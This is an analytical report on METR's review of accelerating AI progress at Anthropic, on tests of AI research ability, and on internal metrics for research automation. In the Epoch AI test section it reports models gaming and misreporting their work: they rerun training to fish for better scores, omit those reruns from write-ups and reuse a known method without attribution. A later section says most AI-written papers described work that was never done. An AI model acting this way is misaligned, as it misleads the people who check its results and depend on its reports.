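The review ran from 12 August to 29 October. METR's team was equivalent to two and a half full-time people, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). Anthropic gave the team benchmark scores for unreleased models, sample tasks and answers, and historical figures on the efficiency of pre-training and reinforcement learning. The team also saw training compute by area, headcounts, records of which staff had produced which advances, code output,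 spending on AI agents and internal surveys.

The team held about 15 interviews with key staff on a wide range of topics, which were agreed in advance and excluded particularly sensitive matters. Two Anthropic researchers, who METR believes know the most at the company about measuring the acceleration, collected data, ran analyses and gave feedback. METR therefore relied on Anthropic for some of the analysis as well as the data. Anthropic could also decline requests, and in a few cases it withheld relevant information that it considered too sensitive. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* explains that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for such work, though AI companies give it access to their models.

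METR sent Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not already public, and METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. The findings did depend on it. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions freely but removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

### A year at nearly twice the old slope

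The main evidence Anthropic left in is the AECI scores, which have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval: 1.5 to 2.8). In April, Anthropic put its earlier rate at 13.6 points a year, so the new rate would be about 26.

The interval accounts for scatter in the scores, but not for the possibility that the analysts chose a poor way to draw the lines. METR also tried other statistical methods, sets of benchmarks and selections of models. EconoTimes gives the range of results as 1.1x to 2.9x. A result of 1.1x would mean almost no acceleration, but Luisa Rodriguez, who covered the findings on the 80,000 Hours podcast, said that almost every version came out at around 2x.

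The case for faster progress is much stronger than it was in the spring because of three unreleased models, which METR calls Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. The Indian Express reports that Model 2 finished training in July, Model 3 in August to September, and Model 4 in September to October. Infobae reports that METR's figure is higher than the 1.7x in Anthropic's system card for Haiku 5.5 because of these models.

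The extra time matters more than the extra 0.2. If Anthropic had made only a single jump of 5.8 points at Mythos Preview, the measured speed-up would have fallen to about 1.4x by now. At 1.9x, the newest models would instead be about 12 points above the old trend line. So Anthropic's lead over its past trend has roughly doubled since Mythos Preview, which a single jump in April cannot explain.

METR's overall judgement also draws on the redacted evidence. Most of the staff on the project believe that in October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. METR says it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3x or 3x, and that the team still disagrees.

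### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Anthropic's compute was growing, but doubling the pace of progress through compute alone would take growth of more than 50x a year, which would be hard to miss in the company's records. METR also had figures for separate areas of training, so it could detect a shift between pre-training and reinforcement learning that would not show in the total.

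AI's role is much less certain. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If Anthropic's progress is now twice as fast as before, it would be about 1.2 times as fast without AI. EconoTimes reports that METR had no decisive evidence for AI's role and that Anthropic's staff disagreed about its size.

Part of the argument is an attempt to rule out other explanations. As Rodriguez summarises it, a burst of hiring, a large new dataset or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration but could not have sustained it for this long. The example of reasoning models weakens this argument, because they came from human research and the steeper trend that followed them lasted well over a year.

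The timing also fits, but only roughly, as the slope changes at about the time Claude became able to write code by itself for hours. Researchers have to turn faster coding into better methods and train a model with them before benchmark scores go up, so coding agents that became useful in October 2025 could hardly have improved a model released the next month. METR therefore thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025. This agrees with Anthropic's statement in April that people, not AI, had made the advances behind Mythos Preview.

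Greenblatt's formula gives a rough estimate of how AI's contribution could have grown. The uplift for the end of 2025 is the square root of the 2.5-fold rise in merged code, as in Kwa's simplest model, and is probably too high.

| Date | Researcher uplift | Pace of overall progress from AI's help alone |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2025, from code output | 1.6x | 1.2x |
| Second quarter of 2026, Kwa's estimate | 2.5x | 1.4x |
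| October 2026, uplift needed for METR's 80% | 4.2x | 1.8x |

On these numbers, AI explains about a fifth of a doubled pace at the end of 2025 and less than half of it in the spring. For AI to explain 80%, uplift would have had to rise from 2.5x to about 4.2x by October. That is a large increase, but staff estimated their own gains at twice what they had reported a few months earlier. METR treats the size of the gains staff report as very weak evidence, and the change in those reports over time may not be much stronger evidence.

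If AI's share grew so quickly while the total stayed near 2x, the effect of the other causes must have shrunk about as fast, which is odd. This may have happened, since the gains from a breakthrough often come early. Alternatively, the pace may still be rising, in which case a straight line through the year's scores averages a slower start with a faster finish. METR says its estimate could be too low, partly because there are signs that some growth rates have recently risen further. The scores alone can't distinguish between these two explanations, because there are so few models since October 2025.

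The interviews contain more direct evidence. One researcher described finding promising directions only because people can "spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks". A count of merged code would miss this change in which experiments people try. AI still helps mostly by assisting researchers. METR learned of some signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more, but AI had not yet carried out any major, high-impact part of model training independently. According to Anthropic's own figures, which Rodriguez cites, Claude was doing almost none of the company's research from start to finish in early 2026 and about a quarter of it by August, under human supervision.

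### The search for bottlenecks

METR looked for limits in algorithmic progress, training compute, experiment compute and data, and saw no evidence of a significant bottleneck that would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. It concluded from this, and from the absence of strongly diminishing returns, that there was a significant risk of still faster acceleration.

METR has little confidence in this result. Its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as Anthropic supplied more detail, and METR says it may be missing important ones. Outsiders can't judge the result because Anthropic redacted the analysis.

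The finding also doesn't rule out a bottleneck that prevents further acceleration but not further progress. If a shortage of experiment compute kept Anthropic from exceeding twice its old pace, progress would continue, and the forecast of no significant bottleneck would still be correct.

Such a shortage would be hard to see in advance. In the production function for labour and compute, with equal weights, fixed compute and a 4.2x uplift to labour, research effort rises 1.6-fold if the elasticity of substitution is 0.5 and twofold if it is 1. A company could easily mistake one case for the other, even though further labour uplift can never raise research effort above twice its original level in the first case and has no such limit in the second.

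METR's central estimates count slightly against the tightest limits. If AI's help makes overall progress 1.8 times as fast, and algorithms account for two-thirds of progress, then algorithmic progress must be about 2.2 times as fast, just above the twofold ceiling. But that margin is tiny compared with METR's range of 1.3x to 3x, and Anthropic's experiment compute may also have grown unusually fast, so this can't settle the argument about compute.

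### Ord's reading of the scores

Toby Ord accepts the scores but attributes part of the faster progress to Mythos Preview's much larger training run, since larger runs tend to bring a one-off gain. According to Rodriguez, Ord finds that without that gain, the slope is only about 1.4 times the old one.

Simple arithmetic gives a similar figure. At 1.9x, Anthropic's models finish the year about 12.2 points above the old line. Subtracting the 5.8 points by which Mythos Preview beat that line leaves 6.4. Adding 6.4 points a year to the old rate of 13.6 is a speed-up of about 1.5x. The same subtraction turns the ends of METR's interval, 1.5x and 2.8x, into 1.1x and 2.4x. If the low end is right and the jump was a one-off, the slope hardly changed.

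But subtracting the whole jump is probably too much. Anthropic's models grew throughout the earlier period, so its old slope already includes gains from larger training runs. Only the part of the jump that came from unusually fast compute growth should be subtracted. In the spring, *Over eight months of progress in two* gave a rough guess that Mythos Preview took about 10^27 calculations to train, which is roughly what Epoch AI's long-run trend would predict for a frontier model of that date. The essay added that this could still be above Anthropic's own trend, in which case later models might return to a slower pace.

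METR reports, based on figures that outsiders can't see, that Anthropic's training compute grew no faster than usual over the whole year. If that is right, an unusually large run in the spring must have been followed by slower growth, and larger runs contributed no more to the year's total gain than in earlier years. The spring run would then affect only when the gains came during the year. Ord's correction would be right only if Anthropic's compute did grow faster than before.

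In a different reply, AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris points out that the scores were not METR's main reason for its conclusion, and that they are prominent in the public version because Anthropic redacted the rest. METR says the redacted evidence made it take the doubling more seriously. This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks METR relied only on the trend in the scores. But readers can't check the redacted evidence, and Ord's objection still applies to most of what they can see.

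Whether the pace has risen 1.4 times or doubled matters in practice. The government in the earlier example, which needs 18 months to respond, would have 20 months at 1.4 times the previous pace but only 14 at double. Even the smaller speedup isn't reassuring about AI's role, because on Kwa's estimate of uplift, AI's help could account for all of it.

### Anthropic compared with its rivals

Anthropic's acceleration looks smaller when its models are compared with other developers' models than with its own earlier ones. The highest score on Epoch AI's public index in September 2026 was still almost exactly on the industry's trend since 2024. If every company had doubled its pace in October 2025 and released its best models promptly, the highest score should have been well above that trend.

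METR suggests that Anthropic may have been behind and caught up, or that its earlier models may have been less tuned to the benchmarks than its rivals' models. In the second case, some of the apparent gain would come from closer tuning to the benchmarks. A slow start would also inflate the measured speedup. If Anthropic's normal rate of progress was 20% higher than its rate in 2023 to 2025, a measured speedup of 1.9x would fall to about 1.6x.

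Naam had already explained Mythos Preview as catching up, since Claude models went from clearly behind OpenAI's to narrowly ahead. Zvi, in *Claude Mythos #3*, replied that new Claude models should still be compared with earlier ones. Claude models had always had particular weaknesses on this index, so if a new one no longer trailed, forecasters should expect more from the models after it. Zvi's comparison is reasonable for forecasting Anthropic's scores, but Naam's is the better guide to whether AI as a whole is progressing faster. A company that is catching up can borrow ideas that others have published or built into products, and it loses that advantage when it reaches the front.

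Comparing unreleased models might show which of these views is right. If Anthropic's were well ahead of anything its rivals had built by October, its later gains could not be catching up. But rivals also hold back their best models, and nobody has published scores for all the companies' unreleased models on one scale.

Karthik Tadepalli, the economist who estimated r at 1.07, tried to test METR's result with public data. Rodriguez reports that he expected to cast doubt on the result but came away convinced. His conclusion carries some weight because it went against his expectation. However, public data can only partly test the result because they exclude the unreleased models and METR's evidence about the cause.

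### Tasks that are easy to grade

The AECI consists of tasks with checkable answers, and METR's estimate of 2x covers only "well-specified" work. Anthropic may have made much less progress on jobs where the goal is vague, the feedback is slow or several people have to agree. METR says it is less certain how the acceleration carries over to such work.

Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) that the gap is already large. Using data from inside OpenAI and Google, he finds that AI handles much shorter tasks in real research than benchmark trends imply, and that the gap widened between June and October. He uses hardly any Anthropic data because the company has not released similarly detailed figures. His evidence therefore can't refute METR's estimate for Anthropic, but it is a good reason not to assume that a doubled benchmark slope means everything is improving twice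 as fast.

The index could also underestimate the acceleration. One reason METR gives is that AI's scores on mathematics benchmarks have not been rising much faster, even though AI began to solve Millennium Prize Problems in the same period. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a METR follow-up on public models from 20 November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) likewise conclude that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

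### What outsiders have to take on trust

Anthropic told METR that its redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". An account of what makes research faster is that kind of information, so the redactions most affect the evidence about what caused the faster progress. Readers can examine the slope, try Ord's correction and look at public scores, but they have almost no way to check the 80% figure.

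METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than would be ideal for questions this serious. Publishing everything would have let other experts offer their own interpretations, though it might not have settled the argument, because much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. Zvi would like Congress to obtain the full version, by subpoena if necessary.

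Sam McCandlish responded for Anthropic on the day of publication, in a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat. He said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, though by how much was hard to pin down. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In his view, explaining what drives the speed-up would help other developers go faster too, which would worsen the risks that worry METR. This concern is reasonable, but withholding the explanation also suits Anthropic commercially, and McCandlish himself called the information commercially sensitive.

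McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish a report within weeks analyzing its own pace. According to Rodriguez, the company went further than McCandlish in a later filing for its stock market listing, saying it had now crossed its own threshold for a dramatic acceleration, given its current pace and what it expected of its next models. In August, Anthropic had reported a speed-up of less than 2x, and METR thought that report understated the acceleration.

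### Who changed their minds

Ryan Greenblatt says he was seriously wrong about 2026. He had forecast that AI would make overall progress 1.15 to 1.3 times as fast. He now says METR's report makes him think superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, is much more likely within one to two years. Shlegeris sees about a one in three chance that companies build superintelligence within the next year.

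To match METR's estimate of 80%, Greenblatt's formula requires a 4.2x gain in research labour, far more than the 1.55x he had estimated six months earlier, in April. Even with an exponent of 0.7, the highest he considered plausible, the gain has to be about 3.1x, twice his estimate.

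## What tests of AI research ability can warn of

It took METR about a year to confirm that Anthropic's models had begun improving faster, because a new trend takes several models to establish. A test of research skill could give earlier warning, because the skill has to exist months before it can affect the trend. If a new model is good at inventing training methods, its developer still has to use it to find a better method and then train another model with that method before any capability score goes up.

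A failed test should also be informative, since AI cannot speed up research by doing work it can't do. But research takes several skills, and today's models are far better at carrying out a specified experiment than at choosing what to try next or running an open-ended project.

### Carrying out experiments

Anthropic repeats the same test of execution with every new model. It gives Claude code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speedup of about 3x in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52x in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach 4x. The speedup depends heavily on how slow the starting code is, so the comparison between models is more informative than the 52x itself.

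In another experiment from April 2026, Anthropic's agents had to find a way for a weaker model to supervise the training of a stronger one. Anthropic measured how much of a gap they closed:

$$\text{share} = \frac{\text{result} - \text{starting point}}{\text{reference} - \text{starting point}}$$

The gap was the difference between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23% of it in about a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of compute. The agents designed every experiment themselves, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. The result also did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

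Epoch AI set a harder task, which Owen and Bye (2026) describe in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* It gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 GPU-hours to invent a post-training method that beat a strong existing one. The reference was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent method in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper or had internet access. On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, apparently by copying older methods. Sol's method also slowed training, and its share of the gain fell to 15% when Epoch compared scores at similar running times and counted only the improvements that the task allowed. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

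Agents closed 97% of the gap in one experiment and at most 15% in the other, although both gave them a score to improve. The difference is probably due partly to the choice of reference. Anthropic's human researchers had a week, whereas SDPO is a published method, and researchers tend to publish the methods that worked. A typical research team with 3,000 GPU-hours might also fall well short of SDPO. The 15% is good evidence that Sol could not replace the best human work on this problem, but it doesn't show how Sol compares with an ordinary researcher.

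Both models also misled the people checking their work. They repeated almost identical training runs until random variation produced a better score, and Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Sol's write-up left out the reruns. This matters even to a company that only wants AI to assist its researchers, because they save less time if they have to check every result.

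Newer models did better but still fell short of SDPO, even though their training data probably described it. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the method, without mentioning where it came from. Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it but stopped after several failed experiments, so making the idea work is difficult too, not just having it.

### Choosing what to try next

*TastyBench*, a project to measure how well models choose experiments, treats this judgement as a multiplier on compute. Judgement is harder to test than execution because there is often no agreed right answer.

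Anthropic's solution was to use hindsight. It looked through real research sessions from January to March 2026 and found 129 moments at which a researcher working with Claude had taken an unproductive detour. It showed various models only the work up to each of these moments and asked them to propose a next step. A separate Claude model with access to the rest of the session then judged whether the model's proposal was better than what the researcher had done. Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, beat the researcher 51% of the time. In April 2026, Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time.

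With 129 cases, each figure has a margin of error of eight or nine points, so the improvement is probably real but could be much smaller than 13 points. The researcher had also made a poor move in all of these cases. At 127 other moments, where the researcher had made a strong move, the models' suggestions beat the researcher's move only about 20% of the time. If Mythos Preview wins 64% of the time against poor moves and 20% against strong ones, more than two-thirds of the researcher's moves would have to be poor for it to beat the researcher overall. Such a model would be a bad replacement for most researchers, but it could still be a useful assistant to someone who can tell which of its suggestions to take.

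Choosing between whole projects appears to be harder for models. For *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked experienced AI safety researchers to score research proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept the 92 pairs of proposals that had confident verdicts and scores at least two points apart out of five. They estimated that human researchers would pick the preferred proposal 77% of the time. Almost none of the models did clearly better than the 50% expected from guessing. Fable 5 did best at 60%, while Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were close to 50%.

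These results show no sign that judgement about projects is improving, but a small improvement could not be detected because the margin of error is about 10 points either way. Cutting it to 2.5 points would take nearly 1,500 pairs. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides a larger set of 1,099 machine-learning proposals, reconstructed from conference submissions and labelled with reviewers' soundness scores.

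Using human opinion as the answer key would still be a problem with a larger sample. Before their discussions, the TASTE researchers agreed with each other only 53% of the time. Nobody carried out the proposals to see which would succeed, so a model with better judgement than the researchers could score badly for disagreeing with them. A commenter on the *TASTE* post on the forum LessWrong estimated that people spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and doubted that either they or the models had enough time to form a considered opinion.

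Anthropic's comparison avoids some of this by using the outcome of the session, though it relies on one Claude model to judge another. It also covers smaller decisions, for which the model has logs and results to reason from. Models may be getting better at choosing the next step within an investigation while still being poor at choosing which investigation to start.

### Running a whole project

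Some developers have tested whether AI can complete whole research projects by submitting AI-written papers to peer review. The AI Scientist-v2 system produced three papers for a 2025 workshop, and one scored above the acceptance threshold. But a developer can submit many papers and report only the successes. Reviewing is also inconsistent. When NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, sent the same papers to two committees, each committee rejected about half of the papers the other accepted.

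Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, introduced an alternative called a shadow evaluation. They gave an agent the central question of an unpublished paper and asked the paper's authors to review what it produced. The two questions tested were whether changes to a language model's weights can control its personality traits, and how to detect when a model that works on tables of data has become less accurate on new data. An agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each, with $3,000 to spend on running the model and a separate budget for chips.

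The reviewers rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering, including literature reviews, repairs to broken GPU environments and hundreds of experiments. Before the study, 9 of 11 collaborators had expected an agent to get stuck in a loop of errors it couldn't resolve, but this didn't happen. The reviewers found the agents' initial ideas reasonable and similar to their own early approaches.

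When those ideas ran into difficulty, the agents rejected promising hypotheses after small, weak experiments and settled on less interesting ones. The personality agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but stopped after five. The other agent considered six approaches, discarded them all within 14 hours, and spent most of the remaining time defending a negative result. AI reviewers repeatedly pointed out serious problems, and the agents added caveats and narrowed their claims. Neither agent started again, although each had spent less than half of its model budget.

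Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own agent software, with similar results. Sol did find a more realistic dataset, but it spent nearly all its money in just over two days and had little left for writing the paper.

Two papers are a small sample. If agents like these could write an acceptable paper half of the time, both papers would still fail one time in four. The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers and had their own approaches to compare them with. Several members of the core team also doubt that runaway self-improvement is imminent, and they acknowledge that this could have affected their choices. The very low scores and the detailed logs are more convincing than the two rejections, because they show the agents failing in similar ways on different questions.

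Larger tests with newer models gave similar results. The news site Inc. Russia reports that Carnegie Mellon researchers gave nine models 15 open problems in fields such as plasma physics and computational chemistry. None of the 135 papers the models wrote met all the conditions, and 114 failed a check for scientific integrity, usually because the model described work it had not done. GPT-6 Astra wrote 11 of the 21 papers that passed this check. But it was also the judge, and human scientists agreed with its verdicts on scientific quality only about two-thirds of the time. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

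### Why these tests are unreliable alarms

Scores on execution tests rise early, but the tests soon saturate. In CORE-Bench, a model has to rerun the code behind a published paper and reproduce its results. Models went from about 20% success in 2024 to saturating the benchmark fifteen months later. By the ECI formula, a model needs 13 more ECI points to go from 20% to 80% on a benchmark as steep as ARC-AGI. The frontier has recently gained that much in about ten months. If progress were twice as fast, the benchmark would be useful for only about five months.

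Testers can build harder tasks, but then they have to decide what counts as success. METR (2026) found that its time-horizon estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it treated cheating. In *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record*, Buntz (2026) reports estimates from 11.3 hours to more than 270 hours. The gap is about 4.6 doublings, or a year and a half of progress if horizons double every four months, as Anthropic says they now do.

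New tests also become outdated when models learn the answers. Epoch's reference method was new to Sol and Fable 5, but it was probably in the next generation's training data before Epoch finished writing up the results. An unpublished paper solves this problem only once. The paper on personality traits is now public, so the next shadow evaluation needs a new question and more authors willing to spend days on a review.

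Another problem is that testing whether an agent can train a frontier model would cost far too much, so testers use much smaller tasks. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming*, for example, had agents speed up the training of an image classifier on a single chip. OpenRSI, an early-stage benchmark project, plans tasks that use roughly 5,800 to 20,900 hours of H100 time per run. If the chips run at 40% of their rated speed, the largest would take about 3 × 10^22 calculations. The rough guess for Mythos Preview's training run was more than 30,000 times larger. As with other small experiments, success on these tasks may not carry over to frontier models.

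Outsiders may also be testing weaker systems than the ones companies use. According to *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Anthropic deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research. Fable 5's failure in Epoch's test may therefore understate what the underlying model can do.

The most serious limitation is that models can speed up research without passing any test of autonomous work. METR found that AI was still mostly assisting researchers at Anthropic when the company's progress doubled. Greenblatt's formula implies that AI has to make researchers 5.3 times as productive to double overall progress. Under Amdahl's law, productivity would reach that level if AI did 81% of the work almost instantly and people did the rest at their old speed. The remaining 19% could include every important decision about what to study.

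GPT-5.6 Sol shows how useful a model can be without being able to do original research. OpenAI advertised that Sol had helped post-train Luna, a smaller model, and had saved its researchers several weeks. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* notes that Sol did this from a fairly underspecified prompt. But Sol achieved only 15% of the gain in Epoch's test and failed the shadow evaluation. Carrying out a known kind of training is a different job from inventing a better one, though a company benefits from automating either.

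Researchers disagree about how much open-ended research matters to AI progress. Anthropic argues that most progress is incremental, with developers scaling something up, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again. If so, execution tests may be the better guide to acceleration, and AI systems' failure on open-ended projects is not very reassuring. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much frontier development depends on open-ended research. That dependence may also change as the easier incremental improvements run out.

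A model can also pass a developer's threshold and still fall short at real work. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) reports that no GPT-5.6 model reached the "High" threshold for self-improvement. By November, GPT-6.2 Astra had become the first model released by OpenAI to reach it, according to Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Yet GPT-6.2 Astra was one of the six models that did not meet Epoch's standard for an employee.

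### The most informative early sign

Another record on a task with a fixed score would add little, since models already beat skilled people on several such tasks. A clear improvement in models' ability to judge research would be more informative. If an AI reviewer could reliably distinguish good research from bad, developers could use reinforcement learning to train models on open-ended projects, as they already do on problems with checkable answers. Kirgis and colleagues think this could lead to quick progress.

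Their results don't show whether such a reviewer already exists. The agents' self-reviews never recommended accepting either paper, and the human experts agreed. But both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well. A better test would mix in strong unpublished papers and check whether the AI reviewer recommends accepting them. Testers could also check later which findings other researchers had reproduced.

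The strongest early warning would be judgement that improves across two or more generations of models, together with the first clear successes on new open-ended questions. These successes should include projects in which the agent's first idea failed and it found a better one, because the agents in the shadow evaluations did worst at this. They should also span different kinds of research. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* divides an AI company's work into more than sixty tasks and rates how far AI automates each one on a scale from 0 to 5. Testers could use these ratings to see whether progress was spreading beyond coding.

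Ten shadow evaluations per generation would be enough to detect a large change. An agent with a 10% chance of writing an acceptable paper would get four or more acceptances out of ten about 1% of the time, while one with a 50% chance would do so 83% of the time. At the budget Kirgis and colleagues used, running the models for ten projects would cost about $30,000, plus the chips and the reviewers' time. Rerunning the successful methods at ten and a hundred times the scale would cost much more, but it would show whether they were likely to help a frontier model.

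If AI systems kept failing these tests, that would be much weaker evidence that progress was not speeding up. Full automation would seem less likely in the near future, but AI assistance could still be making a company's researchers faster. To detect that, testers would need to measure how much more the researchers achieve with AI than without it.

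## What data from inside AI companies would show

An AI company already has most of the information that would show how far it has automated its research. It knows what it spends on chips and salaries, what it uses the chips for and how many researchers it employs. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics that companies could track, ranging from test scores to lists of what AI agents may do without human approval. Five of them are most relevant to whether research automation is speeding up capability growth.

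| Measure | Change that would suggest automation | Timing relative to capability growth | How it could mislead | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute's share of research spending | Rises | Probably leads | Dearer chips and bigger training runs also raise it | The company; outsiders only roughly |
| How researchers spend their time | Moves from coding and running experiments to directing and checking AI | Leads | Priorities can change for other reasons | The company, if it tracks time |
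| How compute is divided among uses | Internal AI agents take a growing share | Leads | More efficient models need less compute for the same work | The company; outside estimates lack detail |
| Research headcount | Falls while research continues at the same pace or faster | Lags | Can keep rising until AI does nearly everything | The company; partly visible on LinkedIn |
| Compute needed to reach a fixed score | Falls faster than before, and keeps doing so | Leads slightly | Better data or larger runs can have the same effect | The company; outsiders for released models |

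Chan and colleagues warn that many of their metrics lag because they record automation that has already happened. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* recommends efficiency and spending on research as earlier signs than the ones Anthropic was using. These claims are compatible, because a measure can lag automation and still change months before the company's next models show any gain.

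Compute's share of spending is simple accounting:

$$\text{compute share} = \frac{\text{compute costs for research}}{\text{total research spending}} \times 100$$

Suppose a company spends two-thirds of its research budget on compute and the price of chips goes up 30%. If it keeps using as many chips as before, compute's share rises from 67% to 72%, even though AI hasn't taken over any work.

Data on how the company divides its compute helps to separate these causes, because automation should increase the share used by the company's internal agents. Comparing the agents' compute with the compute that serves customers also helps to account for ordinary growth. OpenAI's report that internal coding agents' share of its research compute had grown 100-fold is a signal of this kind. But that share must have started at 1% or less, so the multiple alone doesn't show whether agents now use most of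 OpenAI's research compute or very little of it. Companies guard such figures closely, and many stopped disclosing even their pre-training compute in 2024.

Records of how researchers spend their time would show how much of it goes to coding, which can't be determined from the volume of code alone. In Kwa's (2026) model, the rise in merged code at Anthropic is consistent with researchers now spending anywhere from 17% to 83% of their time coding. If the figure is 17%, making coding instant would free only that share of their time, and most further gains would have to come from AI's help with other work. Chan and colleagues suggest software that uses AI to sort what is on a researcher's screen into activities such as designing experiments, prompting an agent or checking its output. Staff may object to this monitoring, and the software would miss any thinking they do away from their desks.

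Headcount is a poor early sign that AI research is being automated. As long as progress depends on something only people can do, AI makes those people more valuable, so a company may want more of them.

Efficiency is the closest of these measures to capability. With compute growing 5x a year and efficiency 10x, doubling the pace of capability growth through algorithms alone would require efficiency to grow about 500x a year. A company would almost certainly notice gains that large, but it would still have to find out what caused them. Efficiency can also improve when the best models don't, for example if reaching 50% on a benchmark takes less compute every year but the best score stays at 75%.

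### Counting the tasks AI can do

If AI did everything except set the direction of research, progress would still depend on the few people who set it. Chan and colleagues point out that automating this last task could speed up progress dramatically while barely affecting these figures. To anticipate the acceleration, a company would need to know which tasks people still had to do.

Epoch AI's list, published in June 2026, is an attempt to keep track of the tasks that make up AI research. Economists who study automation often use O\*NET, a database that breaks about 1,000 American jobs into tasks, but its tasks are far too broad for this purpose. For the job closest to AI researcher, one task is "Analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software", which could describe almost anything an AI engineer does. Epoch's tasks are narrower and fall into six categories that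 follow the research cycle. The category for running things, for example, includes watching training runs for problems, keeping large clusters of chips working and keeping models available to customers. Epoch tried to split any task whose parts AI would probably automate at very different times.

On Epoch's rating scale, a 3 means AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At 4 it does most of the task from a general request while a person supervises and approves the result, and at 5 it needs little or no human involvement. Epoch's first ratings are its own quite subjective judgements. A company could replace them with data by asking staff how much AI helps with each task, or by sorting its logs of AI use into the same categories.

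The number of automated tasks doesn't measure how much faster research is going, however. Suppose research consisted of 60 equally long tasks. If AI did 54 of them instantly, research could go at most 10 times as fast. At 57 the limit would be 20 times, and at 59 it would be 60 times. The rise from 54 to 59 would look small on a chart, but it would raise the limit sixfold. Real tasks also aren't equally long. If the last six took up half of researchers' time, automating the other 54 would at most double the pace. Epoch AI acknowledges that forecasters would need to know which tasks matter for an intelligence explosion, and that the list may change. For instance, AI systems might not need to write each other memos, and they might make progress in ways that don't resemble human research.

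Companies already publish cruder figures. Claude's share of Anthropic's merged code is now above 80%, up from the low single digits before the coding agent Claude Code came out as a preview in February 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. Claude's share would also be 80% if people wrote as much code as before and Claude added four times that amount. Anthropic's figures look closer to this than to Claude taking over 80% of the coding that people used to do. Anthropic now merges eight times as much code per engineer as before, and even a fifth of that is 1.6 times the old amount.

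Anthropic's figure that Claude did about a quarter of the company's research end to end by August is more informative. Claude worked under human supervision, so this is a 4 rather than a 5 on Epoch's scale. The effect on research speed depends on what Anthropic counted. If Claude did a quarter of the work that people would otherwise have done, and did it instantly, research would go about a third faster. If it ran a quarter of all experiments, many of them could be minor ones that nobody would have run by hand, so the gain could be much smaller.

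### What employees report

Asking staff about their gains is easier than tracking their work. Anthropic's employees reported gains of 2x in February 2026, 4x in April and about 12x in October. The April figure came from a Slack poll of about 130 people. The Indian Express describes the 12x figure as an average, while Infobae describes it as an upper figure.

According to Infobae, METR treated the October answers as very weak evidence because people put little effort into them and because a gain for one person is not the same as an acceleration for the whole company. Todd had similar doubts about the April poll, which was informal and overrepresented the people who use AI most.

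Survey results also depend heavily on how the question is worded. Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers about the speed and value of their work. The median respondent reported a 3x gain in speed, but the median gain in value ranged from 1.4x to 2x, depending on how METR phrased the question. Even the value estimates may be too high. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could inspect the public work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. METR's own staff, who know how badly people have judged this in the past, gave the lowest estimates of any group.

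METR suspects that Anthropic's employees have been reporting gains in speed rather than value. If so, we can try to convert their 12x into a value gain, but the result depends on how we assume the two are related. If the ratio of value gains to speed gains is the same as in METR's survey, 12x becomes roughly 6x to 8x. If value gains are instead a fixed power of speed gains, the gap widens as speeds rise, and 12x becomes 2.1x to 4.8x. Under Greenblatt's formula, METR's estimate of AI's role at Anthropic requires an uplift of about 4.2x. That is within the second range but below the first, so we can't tell from the poll whether METR's estimate is right.

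Staff probably overstated uplift by a larger factor in October than in April, because as AI improves, people use it for more work that they would never have done by hand. If the factor had stayed the same, the rise in the polls would mean that uplift had tripled.

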